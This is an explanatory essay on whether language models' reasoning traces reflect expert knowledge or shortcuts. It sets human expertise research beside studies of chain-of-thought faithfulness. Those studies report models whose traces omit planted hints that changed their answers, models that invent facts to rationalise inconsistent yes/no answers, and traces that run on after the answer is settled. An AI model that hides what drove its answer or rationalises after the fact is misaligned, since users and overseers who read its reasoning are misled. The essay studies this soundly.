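# Whether language models' reasoning traces show expert-level knowledge or heuristic shortcuts

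## What separates expert knowledge from a shortcut?

A correct answer can come from expert knowledge or from a shortcut, and you can't tell which from the answer alone. Suppose two doctors look at a chest X-ray of a patient with a fever and a cough, and both correctly diagnose pneumonia. The first sees a white patch where fluid has filled part of the lung. The second notices that the image came from a portable machine, which staff bring to patients too ill to walk to the X-ray department, and knows that many of those patients have pneumonia. Both doctors will be very accurate as long as portable X-rays and pneumonia occur together. But if a man with a broken hip and healthy lungs is X-rayed in bed before surgery, the second doctor will wrongly diagnose pneumonia, while the first will see that his lungs are clear.

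A similar doubt applies to language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the leading models pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do. They usually give reasons too, in the specialist's vocabulary. Researchers disagree about whether such answers come from knowledge organised somewhat like an expert's or from a very large stock of cues that happen to work on the questions people usually ask. The difference hardly shows on ordinary questions, but it matters on unusual ones, which are often why people want an expert.

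### Language models and their reasoning traces

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. It writes by adding a likely one to the text and repeating the computation. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, an automatic procedure measures how far the network's output is from its target and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. All of the model's abilities come from these adjustments, not from rules of grammar or medicine that someone wrote into it.

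Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, developers may train it further on selected examples or reward the outputs that people prefer. For mathematics and programming, they also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The model receives a reward when its attempt passes the check, which makes similar attempts more likely. If the check covers only the final answer, a shortcut that reaches the right answer receives the same reward as a sound derivation.

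Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) explains why this helps. A model that must answer at once can do only a limited amount of computation, which is too little for many problems that need step-by-step work. A model that writes out its steps can use each one in working out the next.

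The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. The report adapted its example answers from real responses. A model without a reasoning trace answers "sugar cube" and then explains the clues, for example by saying that a sugar cube is white but looks dark in coffee and that people keep it on a high shelf. A reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, notes that height and drowning are not essential to pencils or candles, and settles on the coffee bean. The first model's explanation is a stated rule, meaning an explanation that a model gives in its answer rather than in its reasoning trace. It covers every line of the riddle even though the answer is wrong. Whether a trace is better evidence of how a model reached its answer is a separate and disputed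 question.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, a person's score on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. In two standard examples from Millière and Rathkopf, a student who cheats performs well without the competence, and a competent student who freezes with anxiety performs badly. Millière and Rathkopf describe competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions, so that the definition itself does not credit machines with a human kind of knowledge.

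The nearest thing to cheating for a language model is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in its training data. A contaminated model can score well by recall. Millière and Rathkopf use arithmetic to distinguish recall from competence. A system that looked up answers in a giant table of memorised sums would get every sum in the table right but fail on the rest. A system that had learned a general procedure for adding would be competent, even if its procedure looked nothing like the one children learn at school.

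Like an anxious student, a language model can do badly on a test of an ability it has. Millière and Rathkopf draw this warning from an exchange over grammar. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that people outdid language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Lampinen later added a few examples to the prompt to make up for this, and language models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

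Researchers can therefore go wrong in two directions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls them anthropomorphism, which is reading human capacities into a model's output too readily, and anthropodenial, the primatologist Frans de Waal's term for dismissing a capacity because it does not take a recognisably human form. Millière and Rathkopf are especially concerned with one kind of anthropodenial, the assumption that a model which succeeds by a non-human strategy cannot really have the ability. An opponent can answer that human thought is the proper yardstick, because humans are the only undisputed examples of thinking in language and the models learned from human text. They reply that human thought is a good place to start looking but should not be a requirement. If they are right, a model can know what a radiologist knows without thinking like one, though its method must still work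 on new patients.

### What counts as expertise

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, follow the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson in defining expertise as knowledge of one domain that a person acquires through experience or training and that leads to superior, reproducible performance on that domain's tasks. The definition is limited to one domain, reflecting a main finding of the field that superior skill transfers very little. For example, being able to escape checkmate doesn't help a person detect fraud. Expertise differs from intelligence because it comes from experience or training. Superior performance must be reproducible to count as expertise because luck can make almost anyone look good over a few attempts.

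Some researchers leave performance out of their definition of expertise. They choose experts by credentials or by asking colleagues, and then study how those people reason. Larrick and Feiler object that someone can reason impeccably with no effect on results. Their example is an astrologer who explains consistently, even eloquently, how the stars affect human behaviour, but whose predictions don't match what happens. Another astrologer might well consider the explanation expert. The objection applies with some force to language models because they learn from text in which experts explain themselves, so they would probably pick up the manner of explanation whether or not they acquired the knowledge.

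Good results are not sufficient either. The doctor who goes by the portable machine gets superior, reproducible results as long as the hospital's practices stay the same. Ericsson's definition requires knowledge that *leads to* the performance, and psychologists have spent several decades trying to find out what that knowledge consists of.

### Chess masters and chunks

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. He found no large difference in how far ahead they calculated or how many possibilities they examined. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but they considered the right ones, while weaker players spent their time on the consequences of bad moves. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly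 after looking at it for five seconds, while players below master level did much worse. But when the same number of pieces were placed at random, masters did no better than anyone else.

Chase and Simon repeated the experiment with a master, a fairly strong player and a beginner. Shown middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces on the correct squares at the first attempt, the intermediate player about eight and the beginner about four. With randomly placed pieces, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

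Chase and Simon proposed that players remember chunks, groups of pieces stored and recalled as single units. Human short-term memory holds only a handful of items. If a master has room for about five items and recalls 20 or more pieces, each item must contain four or five pieces. Chase and Simon timed how the players put the pieces down and treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between chunks.

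In a further set of nine positions, the master recognised four but recalled them hardly better than the others, with 83 percent of the pieces correct against 79 percent. This counts against explaining the master's recall by memorised games, since knowing the particular game added almost nothing to knowing the kinds of pattern that recur from game to game.

Three players is a very small sample, although their results agreed with de Groot's. Later work has corrected the claim about random boards. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon pooled the chess studies in 1996 and found that stronger players keep a slight advantage even on random boards, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*. In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Gobet extended the analysis to 45 studies and 1,401 participants, in fields from music to computer programming, and again found that experts remember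 random material from their own field somewhat better than novices do. This is probably because a few small patterns survive any shuffling by chance. The finding refines the theory of chunks but does little to weaken it, because experts' large advantage still depends on realistic positions.

Larrick and Feiler caution that chess masters' memory for boards results from their skill and does not explain why they beat weaker players. Masters can memorise a board because they understand it as one moment in a sequence of strategic decisions. Experts in other fields also organise their knowledge around causes. Experienced firefighters, for example, think about the events that produced a fire and those that may follow, whereas novices attend more to its colour and heat.

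### Sorting physics problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just completed a semester of mechanics to group 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The students had no pencil or paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but they sorted the problems on different principles. The undergraduates grouped problems that featured the same objects, under labels such as "rotational things". The doctoral students grouped problems that looked very different but could be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. Researchers have since described this as a contrast between surface features (what a problem looks like) and deep structure (the principle that solves it).

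In textbooks, the objects in a problem and the laws that apply to it usually go together, so Chi and colleagues next wrote 20 problems in which they varied the two separately. One pair of problems differed only in the question at the end. Another pair used the language of energy, although the main principle in each was conservation of momentum, and a student who had taken one mechanics course sorted both under conservation of energy. A physics professor's sorting matched the researchers' own analysis on all but one problem.

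In the same paper, experts and novices circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty. The experts circled fewer words, and the novices had also circled nearly all of them. The experts relied on much the same text but used it differently. Two physicists who thought aloud about the problems described features that the wording never mentions, such as a "before and after" situation or the absence of external forces, and used those features to choose a principle.

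*Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (Wolf, 2012) describes how the 1981 study by Chi and colleagues set the pattern for much later research. Its picture of novices has held up only in part. For *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh (2016) gave 25 problems to 403 students in three classes. None of the eight novices in the 1981 study had used Newton's second law or energy principles as a category. Only one of the three classes received the seven problems that could still be identified from that study, and for those problems 18 percent of its students used Newton's laws and 31 percent used energy principles. Half of the original novices had used inclined planes as a category, compared with 18 to 24 percent of the students in the three classes. Mason and Singh suggest that the original novices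 may have forgotten some of their physics, but this is hard to reconcile with Chi and colleagues' statement that they had only just finished the course. The sample of eight may have been too small to represent beginners.

Surface features can also mislead experts. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (1989), found that experts judged mainly by deep structure but did clearly worse when surface similarity interfered. Experts and novices therefore differ in how much they rely on surface features. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task* (2011), point out that sorting problems by principle is only one of several proxies for expertise in solving them. A single lapse into surface features therefore doesn't prove that someone lacks expertise, nor does naming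 the right law once prove that they can use it.

### Practice and its critics

People acquire expert knowledge slowly. Larrick and Feiler give the usual figure of ten years or 10,000 hours, but the time varies widely, and some chess players have become grandmasters after only 3,000 hours. How people practice also matters. Someone who strums simple pop songs for 10,000 hours stops improving long before the end. Ericsson argued for the importance of deliberate practice, in which learners work attentively on a specific task just beyond their current skill and get prompt, accurate feedback.

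Ericsson and his colleagues also held that differences in people's performance largely reflect how much deliberate practice they have done. The psychologist David Hambrick and his co-workers think this claim is too strong. *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara et al., 2016) summarises a reanalysis in which Hambrick's group found that accumulated practice explained about a third of the variation in performance in chess and music, after excluding measurement error.

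Macnamara, Hambrick and Frederick Oswald then pooled 157 results from more than 11,000 people in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014). They reported that practice explained 26 percent of the variance in performance in games, 21 percent in music, 18 percent in sports, 4 percent in education and less than 1 percent in professions. Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) puts the overall figure at about 12 percent. Since the share of variance is the square of a correlation, 26 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 and 12 percent to one of about 0.35. These correlations are substantial, and measurement error probably makes them look smaller than they are, but they leave much of the difference between people unexplained.

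Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, separate a weak form of Ericsson's thesis, that nobody becomes an expert without extended practice, from a strong form, that practice is all anybody needs. They judge the strong form to be wrong for chess and music, among other fields. The 2014 figures do not count against the weak form. Practice explained most in games, which may be because games have fixed rules and quick results, whereas people in many professions find out late, or never, whether a judgement was right.

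### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuitive judgement goes wrong. Gary Klein studied firefighting commanders, who mostly thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreement, found that they agreed on most of it, and concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be predictable enough to provide valid cues, meaning cues with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback.

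Waters and Gobet observe that a roulette player gets immediate, accurate feedback on every spin and can practise without limit, but a fair wheel has no regularities to learn. Experience may help almost as little in long-range political forecasting. Philip Tetlock followed highly educated, experienced forecasters for many years and found that their long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

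People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Someone who looked only at his accuracy would have taken him for an expert.

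Kahneman and Klein hold that people cannot tell by feel whether an intuition is correct or comes from a poor rule of thumb, and that they are often confident merely because their information is consistent. They add that expertise is usually uneven even within a profession. Auditors who are skilled with hard figures such as accounts receivable may be much worse at recognizing signs of fraud. It is therefore safer to ask whether the particular task offers valid cues and whether the person or model judging it has had the chance to learn them. Researchers disagree about how far training on text gives a language model that chance.

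Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which supplies the answer. By one estimate, chess masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. We therefore can't dismiss a model's answer as a shortcut just because it looks like pattern matching, since much of human expertise is pattern matching too.

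Speed doesn't reliably separate expert knowledge from a shortcut either. Chess masters see good moves within seconds, but the doctoral students whom Chi and colleagues tested took about 45 seconds a problem on their first sort, compared with 30 for undergraduates, presumably because the doctoral students had to work out which principle applied. Even the number of cues a person uses can mislead. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, a written list of everything visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first, while family doctors and dermatologists did worse. The list was accurate, but only some of its items were relevant to the diagnosis, and it apparently disrupted the experienced doctors' routine for picking those out.

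What remains is the question of which cues a judge uses and whether they stay valid when circumstances change.

### Good heuristics and shortcuts

A heuristic is a simple rule that uses few cues. The word often suggests error, mainly because of the research tradition that Kahneman founded with Amos Tversky, though they wrote at the outset that heuristics are in general quite useful. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has gone much further in their defence. He holds, in Larrick and Feiler's summary, that ordinary thinking is well adapted to processing limited information quickly and accurately. One rule he has studied is the recognition heuristic, which is to assume that when only one of two options is familiar, the familiar one ranks higher. Someone guessing which of two foreign cities is larger, for example, does well to pick the one with the familiar name. The rule ignores nearly everything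 there is to know about the two cities, but it works because people talk and write more about large cities.

Research on clinical prediction lends this some support. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, yet predicted better in almost every case. William Grove and colleagues later analyzed 136 studies, in which formulas did better in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in eight. Kahneman and Klein credit much of the advantage to consistency, because a formula always treats the same case the same way and people do not. These results count against the assumption that a judge who uses more information must judge better. But Kahneman and Klein also stress that most of the tasks were noisy or highly complex, so the results do not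 show that formulas would beat a fire commander at judging whether a floor will hold.

Heuristics go wrong when the cue has little to do with the question. Kahneman and Klein give the example of baseball scouts, who were too impressed by how a player looked despite ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed. In another of their examples, people hear that a student named Julie read fluently at the age of four and must guess her university grades. Most guess a grade about as impressive as the early reading, although early reading is a weak guide to university results. They answer an easier question, how precocious Julie was, and convert the answer into a grade.

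A shortcut is a heuristic whose cue accompanies the right answer in familiar cases but is not what makes the answer right. The portable X-ray machine is such a cue. The white patch on the lung is also a single cue that a doctor can see at a glance, but relying on it is not a shortcut, because the fluid it shows is part of the illness.

The boundary is not always clear. A familiar name does not make a city large, so the recognition heuristic is a shortcut by this definition, though a fairly good one. Much of medicine also relies on signs that accompany a disease but are not the disease itself. Klein's colleagues studied nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first the nurses could not explain how. A few of the signs they used were the opposite of those that indicate infection in adults, so a nurse who relied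 on the adult signs would misjudge newborns. The newborn signs are more reliable than the portable machine because the infection causes them, and would still cause them in a hospital with different routines.

Experts are also better than users of a shortcut at noticing when a case is unusual. Klein considers recognising anomalies one sign of real expertise, and some physicians are known for sensing when a case fits no familiar category and needs a deliberate search for the diagnosis. A doctor who examines the lungs in an X-ray might see that they fit neither pneumonia nor good health, but a doctor who judges only by whether the machine was portable or fixed could not, because every X-ray comes from one or the other.

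## Does a reasoning trace show how the answer was reached?

A reasoning trace reads much like a person thinking aloud, so it helps to know how well people can describe their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their judgements. *Stranger than Fiction* describes one of their experiments, in which people in a consumer survey chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Position strongly influenced the choice, and people tended to prefer the pair furthest to their right, but they did not mention position when explaining their choice.

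These doubts concerned the causes of a judgement. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and what they feel, which sceptics often forget, according to *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*. People may also report causes more accurately than the stocking experiment suggests. In the studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people were more accurate than observers about how they had made their own choices. The observers were also fairly accurate, so some of people's accuracy may come from inference rather than introspection.

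*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that the value of a person's report on their thinking depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People who think aloud while they work put into words what is already in their short-term memory. People who must explain afterwards why they did something often never attended to the reason, so they have to infer it. The paper attributes the inaccurate reports in earlier research to questions of this kind. It treats even a good report as evidence about thinking rather than a direct view of it. Someone who merely agrees that they solved a problem using subgoals provides weak evidence that they did. But if they name particular subgoals that suit the problem and match other evidence of how they solved it, it is hard to explain how they could do so without having used them.

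Practice makes mental steps automatic, so experts can report fewer of them. Medical experts who describe a procedure to beginners typically leave out about 70 percent of the decisions it requires, according to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*. The nurses who recognised infections in newborns could not at first say how they did it. An incomplete or mistaken account therefore doesn't show that a person lacks expertise. Similarly, an unfaithful trace doesn't by itself show that a model used a shortcut, though readers can't tell from such a trace which cue the model used.

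### Three claims about a trace

People who say that a model reasons in its trace may mean any of three things. The model may answer more accurately when it writes a trace. The content of the trace may cause the answer, so that different content would have led to a different answer. Or the trace may faithfully report what produced the answer. One of these can be true without the others. A student may concentrate better when he doodles, even though his answer doesn't depend on what he draws. Another student's written calculations may determine her answer but leave out that she copied the first line from a neighbour.

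Few researchers dispute that reasoning traces are useful. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, agrees in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine. But she adds that a trace isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that researchers can remove much of the text without loss. There is experimental evidence on both points.

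### Planting a hint

One test of faithfulness is much like the stocking experiment. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. The 498 questions came from the standard tests MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the option, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three more presented it as the official answer, one of them by saying it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. The last hint used no words and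 moved the option to the top of the list.

The five written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly. Traces acknowledged the supposed earlier conversation least often (35.5 percent) and the unauthorized access most often (79.4 percent). Moving the option to the top changed only 186 answers.

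The figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Under Young's second method, which started with a keyword search, 97.3 percent of the relevant traces counted as acknowledging the professor, compared with 53.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 judged them. The keyword search counted any trace that referred to the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace can mention the professor and then argue for the same option on other grounds.

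Young took his six kinds of hint from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By Young's account, Chen's group found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, only 39 percent. Young found a rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that DeepSeek may have updated the model between the two studies. Training a model to reason seems to help. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a planted cue 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

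Models mention the hint much less often in their final answers than in their traces. By a rough keyword count, Young found mentions in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

If a false hint attributed to a professor changes a model's answer, a trace that omits the hint can't be a full account of how the model reached that answer. But people rarely include false hints in their questions, and a model might mention ordinary influences more or less often than it mentions such hints.

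### Asking the same question in reverse

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without planting anything in the prompts. For example, they asked models whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and separately whether Buffalo's is larger than Lota's, so one answer should be yes and the other no. They wrote 7,400 such pairs about places, films, books and other things, and collected ten traces for each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same, the model tended to give that answer across similar questions, and its errors on the pair were in the same direction.

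Among leading models up to early 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 19.6 percent of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 5.3 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 16.3 percent without extended thinking and 3.2 percent with a small thinking budget. A much larger budget raised its rate to 7.4 percent, partly because the model more often made up reasons for a yes or no instead of declining to answer for lack of information.

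Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was asked to compare the release dates of two films in a pair of questions, one the reverse of the other. It answered yes to one question 25 times out of 25 and to the other 23 times out of 25. It did not know when one of the films had come out, and in its traces it gave whatever date supported a yes. Any single trace would have looked like a plausible comparison of two dates.

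Arcuschin and colleagues call this rationalisation, but they acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may then produce the answer. The trace would then be a faithful record of bad recall. Against this, they found that the lean towards yes or no was partly present in the models' internal activity before the trace began. The explanation may also differ between models. In 84 percent of the 45 suspect pairs they read from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, the model reasoned identically both times and failed to reverse its yes-or-no answer, which looks more like a slip than rationalisation. In the other six models they examined this way, changing the facts was the most common pattern.

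Some mathematical traces also contain steps that can't have led to the answer. In a school problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote an equation in which a quantity equalled twice itself, then used the correct value of 140 a few lines later without comment.

### Stopping the trace early

If the content of a trace causes the answer, the answer should not be settled before the model has written the trace. Researchers test this by cutting the trace off at later and later points, making the model answer immediately each time, and checking when the answer stops changing.

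Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, report that Qwen3-4B, a small model, changed its answer in only 32 percent of queries. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens (words or word fragments) on average. However, the model kept its first answer far more often on some tasks than on others. It did so in 98 percent of cases when picking a software tool for a job, 59 percent of multiple-choice questions, and only 19 percent of mathematical problems with a numeric answer. The text after the last change may still serve a purpose, since the model may be checking an answer that turns out to be right.

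Difficulty mattered in larger models too. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Besides forcing early answers, the researchers trained a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activity. They also had another language model read the trace so far and check whether it had reached a conclusion. On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the probe could predict the final answer long before the second model could find it in the text. On the harder GPQA questions, the two methods improved at closer to the same rate. The gap between their rates of improvement, where zero means they improved at the same rate, was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so on hard questions that model's trace still lagged some way behind its internal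 state.

Traces in which the model settles on its answer early have been called performative. But backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the model's confidence, so these passages are not just imitations of a person having second thoughts.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) later tried to repeat the early predictions in a much smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and failed. A quarter of the way through the model's traces, a probe predicted the final answer letter 29.4 percent of the time, hardly better than the 26.7 percent it would have scored by always choosing the most common letter. Just before a trace first mentioned another option, the probe usually predicted that option instead. A probe may therefore detect what the model is about to write rather than what it has decided.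 The result doesn't refute Boppana and colleagues, who studied far larger models and found that probes could read the answer earlier as model size increased.

A model that settles on an answer early isn't necessarily using a shortcut. A doctor may recognise measles immediately and then go through the signs for a student's benefit. If a model recalls a fact at once and then writes a page of deliberation, the page is a poor account of how the model reached its answer, but the fact may be exactly what an expert would know.

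### Steps that make no difference

Other experiments test a trace one step at a time. According to Quanta Magazine, between 30 and 60 percent of the steps in the traces of leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the source of that figure. The researchers slightly altered the numbers in a step, stopped the trace there, and measured how much the model's probability for its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was needed, and once with the earlier steps also altered, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without their support. A step's score is the average size of the two changes. For example, if altering a step lowers the probability from 90 to 60 percent in the first condition and from 40 to 20 percent in the second, the step scores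 0.25, the average of 0.30 and 0.20.

Zhao and colleagues called a step decorative if it moved the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On MATH, a set of competition problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60 percent of the traces of Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, the model kept most of its accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

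A check that confirms a correct result doesn't change the answer, so even a genuine check would probably score low. But Zhao and colleagues also found that the model sometimes ignored checks it needed. After they altered the numbers in earlier steps, a correct later check would have let the model recover, yet the model sometimes ignored it and gave the wrong answer. Idle and important steps were mixed throughout the traces with nothing obvious to distinguish them, so someone judging a model's expertise from a trace could easily be impressed by a step the model never used. Still, the same figures mean that between 40 and 70 percent of the steps had at least some effect, and the damage from deleting the important ones is good evidence that the content of the steps matters.

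### Wrong and irrelevant traces

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University challenges the practice of reading traces as reasoning. *Position* (2025) disputes the assumptions that a correct trace and a correct answer go together and that a longer trace means more effort. It is hard to tell whether every step of a trace in ordinary language is valid, so the group turned to mazes, where a program can check each step.

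In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The example traces came from A\*, a standard search procedure that always explores the square with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. A model trained only on mazes and solutions solved 10.0 percent of new mazes, while one also trained on the correct A\* traces solved 79.9 percent. For a third model, the researchers paired each maze with the trace from a different maze. It solved 83.3 percent, although none of its traces were valid for the maze it was solving.

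Training on correct traces did not guarantee valid reasoning either. On the longest mazes in one test, only about half of the model's correct solutions had a valid trace. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths sometimes made valid traces less common among correct solutions. One model's success on the kind of maze it had trained on rose from 56 to 89 percent, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81 to 43 percent. Trace length tracked the difficulty of familiar mazes very closely but was unrelated to the difficulty of an unfamiliar type.

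*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports a similar result from the same group, this time with questions about short texts. A small Llama model, trained on deliberately wrong traces paired with right answers, was asked where else a man had worked while he was employed at a certain university. Its trace cited his job at an air force college, but it correctly answered that he had worked at a museum. The researchers also trained larger models on several styles of trace and asked 100 people to rate the styles. Training on DeepSeek-R1's long traces produced the most accurate models, but readers found those traces the hardest to interpret.

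An irrelevant trace can still help a model because every token gives it another round of computation, and training may teach it to use those rounds regardless of what the words mean. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study at New York University in which strings of dots could serve the same function as a readable trace. Kambhampati compares traces to mumbling to jog one's memory, as part of his broader view that models retrieve approximate matches from their training data.

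The maze results establish that a trace can be useful even when its content is irrelevant to the problem, but not that the models people use ignore the content of their traces. The researchers trained a separate model on wrong traces from the start, although Quanta Magazine describes the experiment as replacing a model's correct traces with wrong ones. Training on wrong traces would have encouraged that model to ignore their content, whereas a model trained on relevant traces may come to rely on their content.

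In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) replaced the traces of finished models, three from the Qwen3 family and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. They also gave each model growing portions of its own trace and made it answer immediately. With the full trace, accuracy was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than with none. Random text of the same length changed accuracy by between −4 and +4 points, so extra text alone does not explain why traces help these models. A trace from another question changed accuracy by between −18 and +3 points. The model's own trace with its tokens in random order helped by up to 11 points, so a little of the benefit came from the words themselves, but most of it required the relevant steps in a sensible order.

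### Problems too hard to answer at once

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) favours the view that hidden computation, rather than the visible trace, produces the answer, but it sets out fair conditions for supporting the opposite view. Changing a relevant step in the trace should change the answer. The same amount of extra computation without the trace's content should help less. The model should also settle on its answer as the trace develops, not before.

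On hard problems, Ballon and colleagues' controls provide evidence about the amount of text, and DeepSeek-R1's behaviour on GPQA provides evidence about the timing. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed the steps themselves. They took traces that had led to correct answers, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model from 2024, the error reached the final answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5 to 74.8 to 57.9 percent. The school arithmetic problems had received different kinds of error, so Jia and Mu also planted wrong numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic, where the error reached the final answer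 64.5 percent of the time.

This pattern makes sense if the model can solve easy problems without its written reasoning but needs it for hard ones. But a planted error may also succeed because the model is uncertain and accepts a confident false statement. Within MMLU, errors succeeded most often on questions about global facts (53.7 percent), which require little working out. A low success rate is ambiguous too. Fewer errors succeeded with a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Jia and Mu tested, which could mean that the model relied less on its trace, or that it used the trace carefully and ignored or corrected the mistakes, as an expert would.

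The evidence that a trace's content causes the answer is much stronger for hard problems than for easy ones, and hard problems are where a trace would be most worth reading. But a trace that contains a long calculation may still be unfaithful, because it can omit the hint or habit that led the model to try that calculation. A trace can also be both causal and faithful and still show a shortcut rather than expert reasoning, as when a model writes that an X-ray came from a portable machine and concludes from this that the patient has pneumonia.

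### Raw traces and summaries

These experiments mainly use open-weight models because researchers need to see the raw trace and often edit it. Arcuschin and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of their study because the company had never shown their raw traces. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has withheld raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024 and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Users generally see a summary instead.

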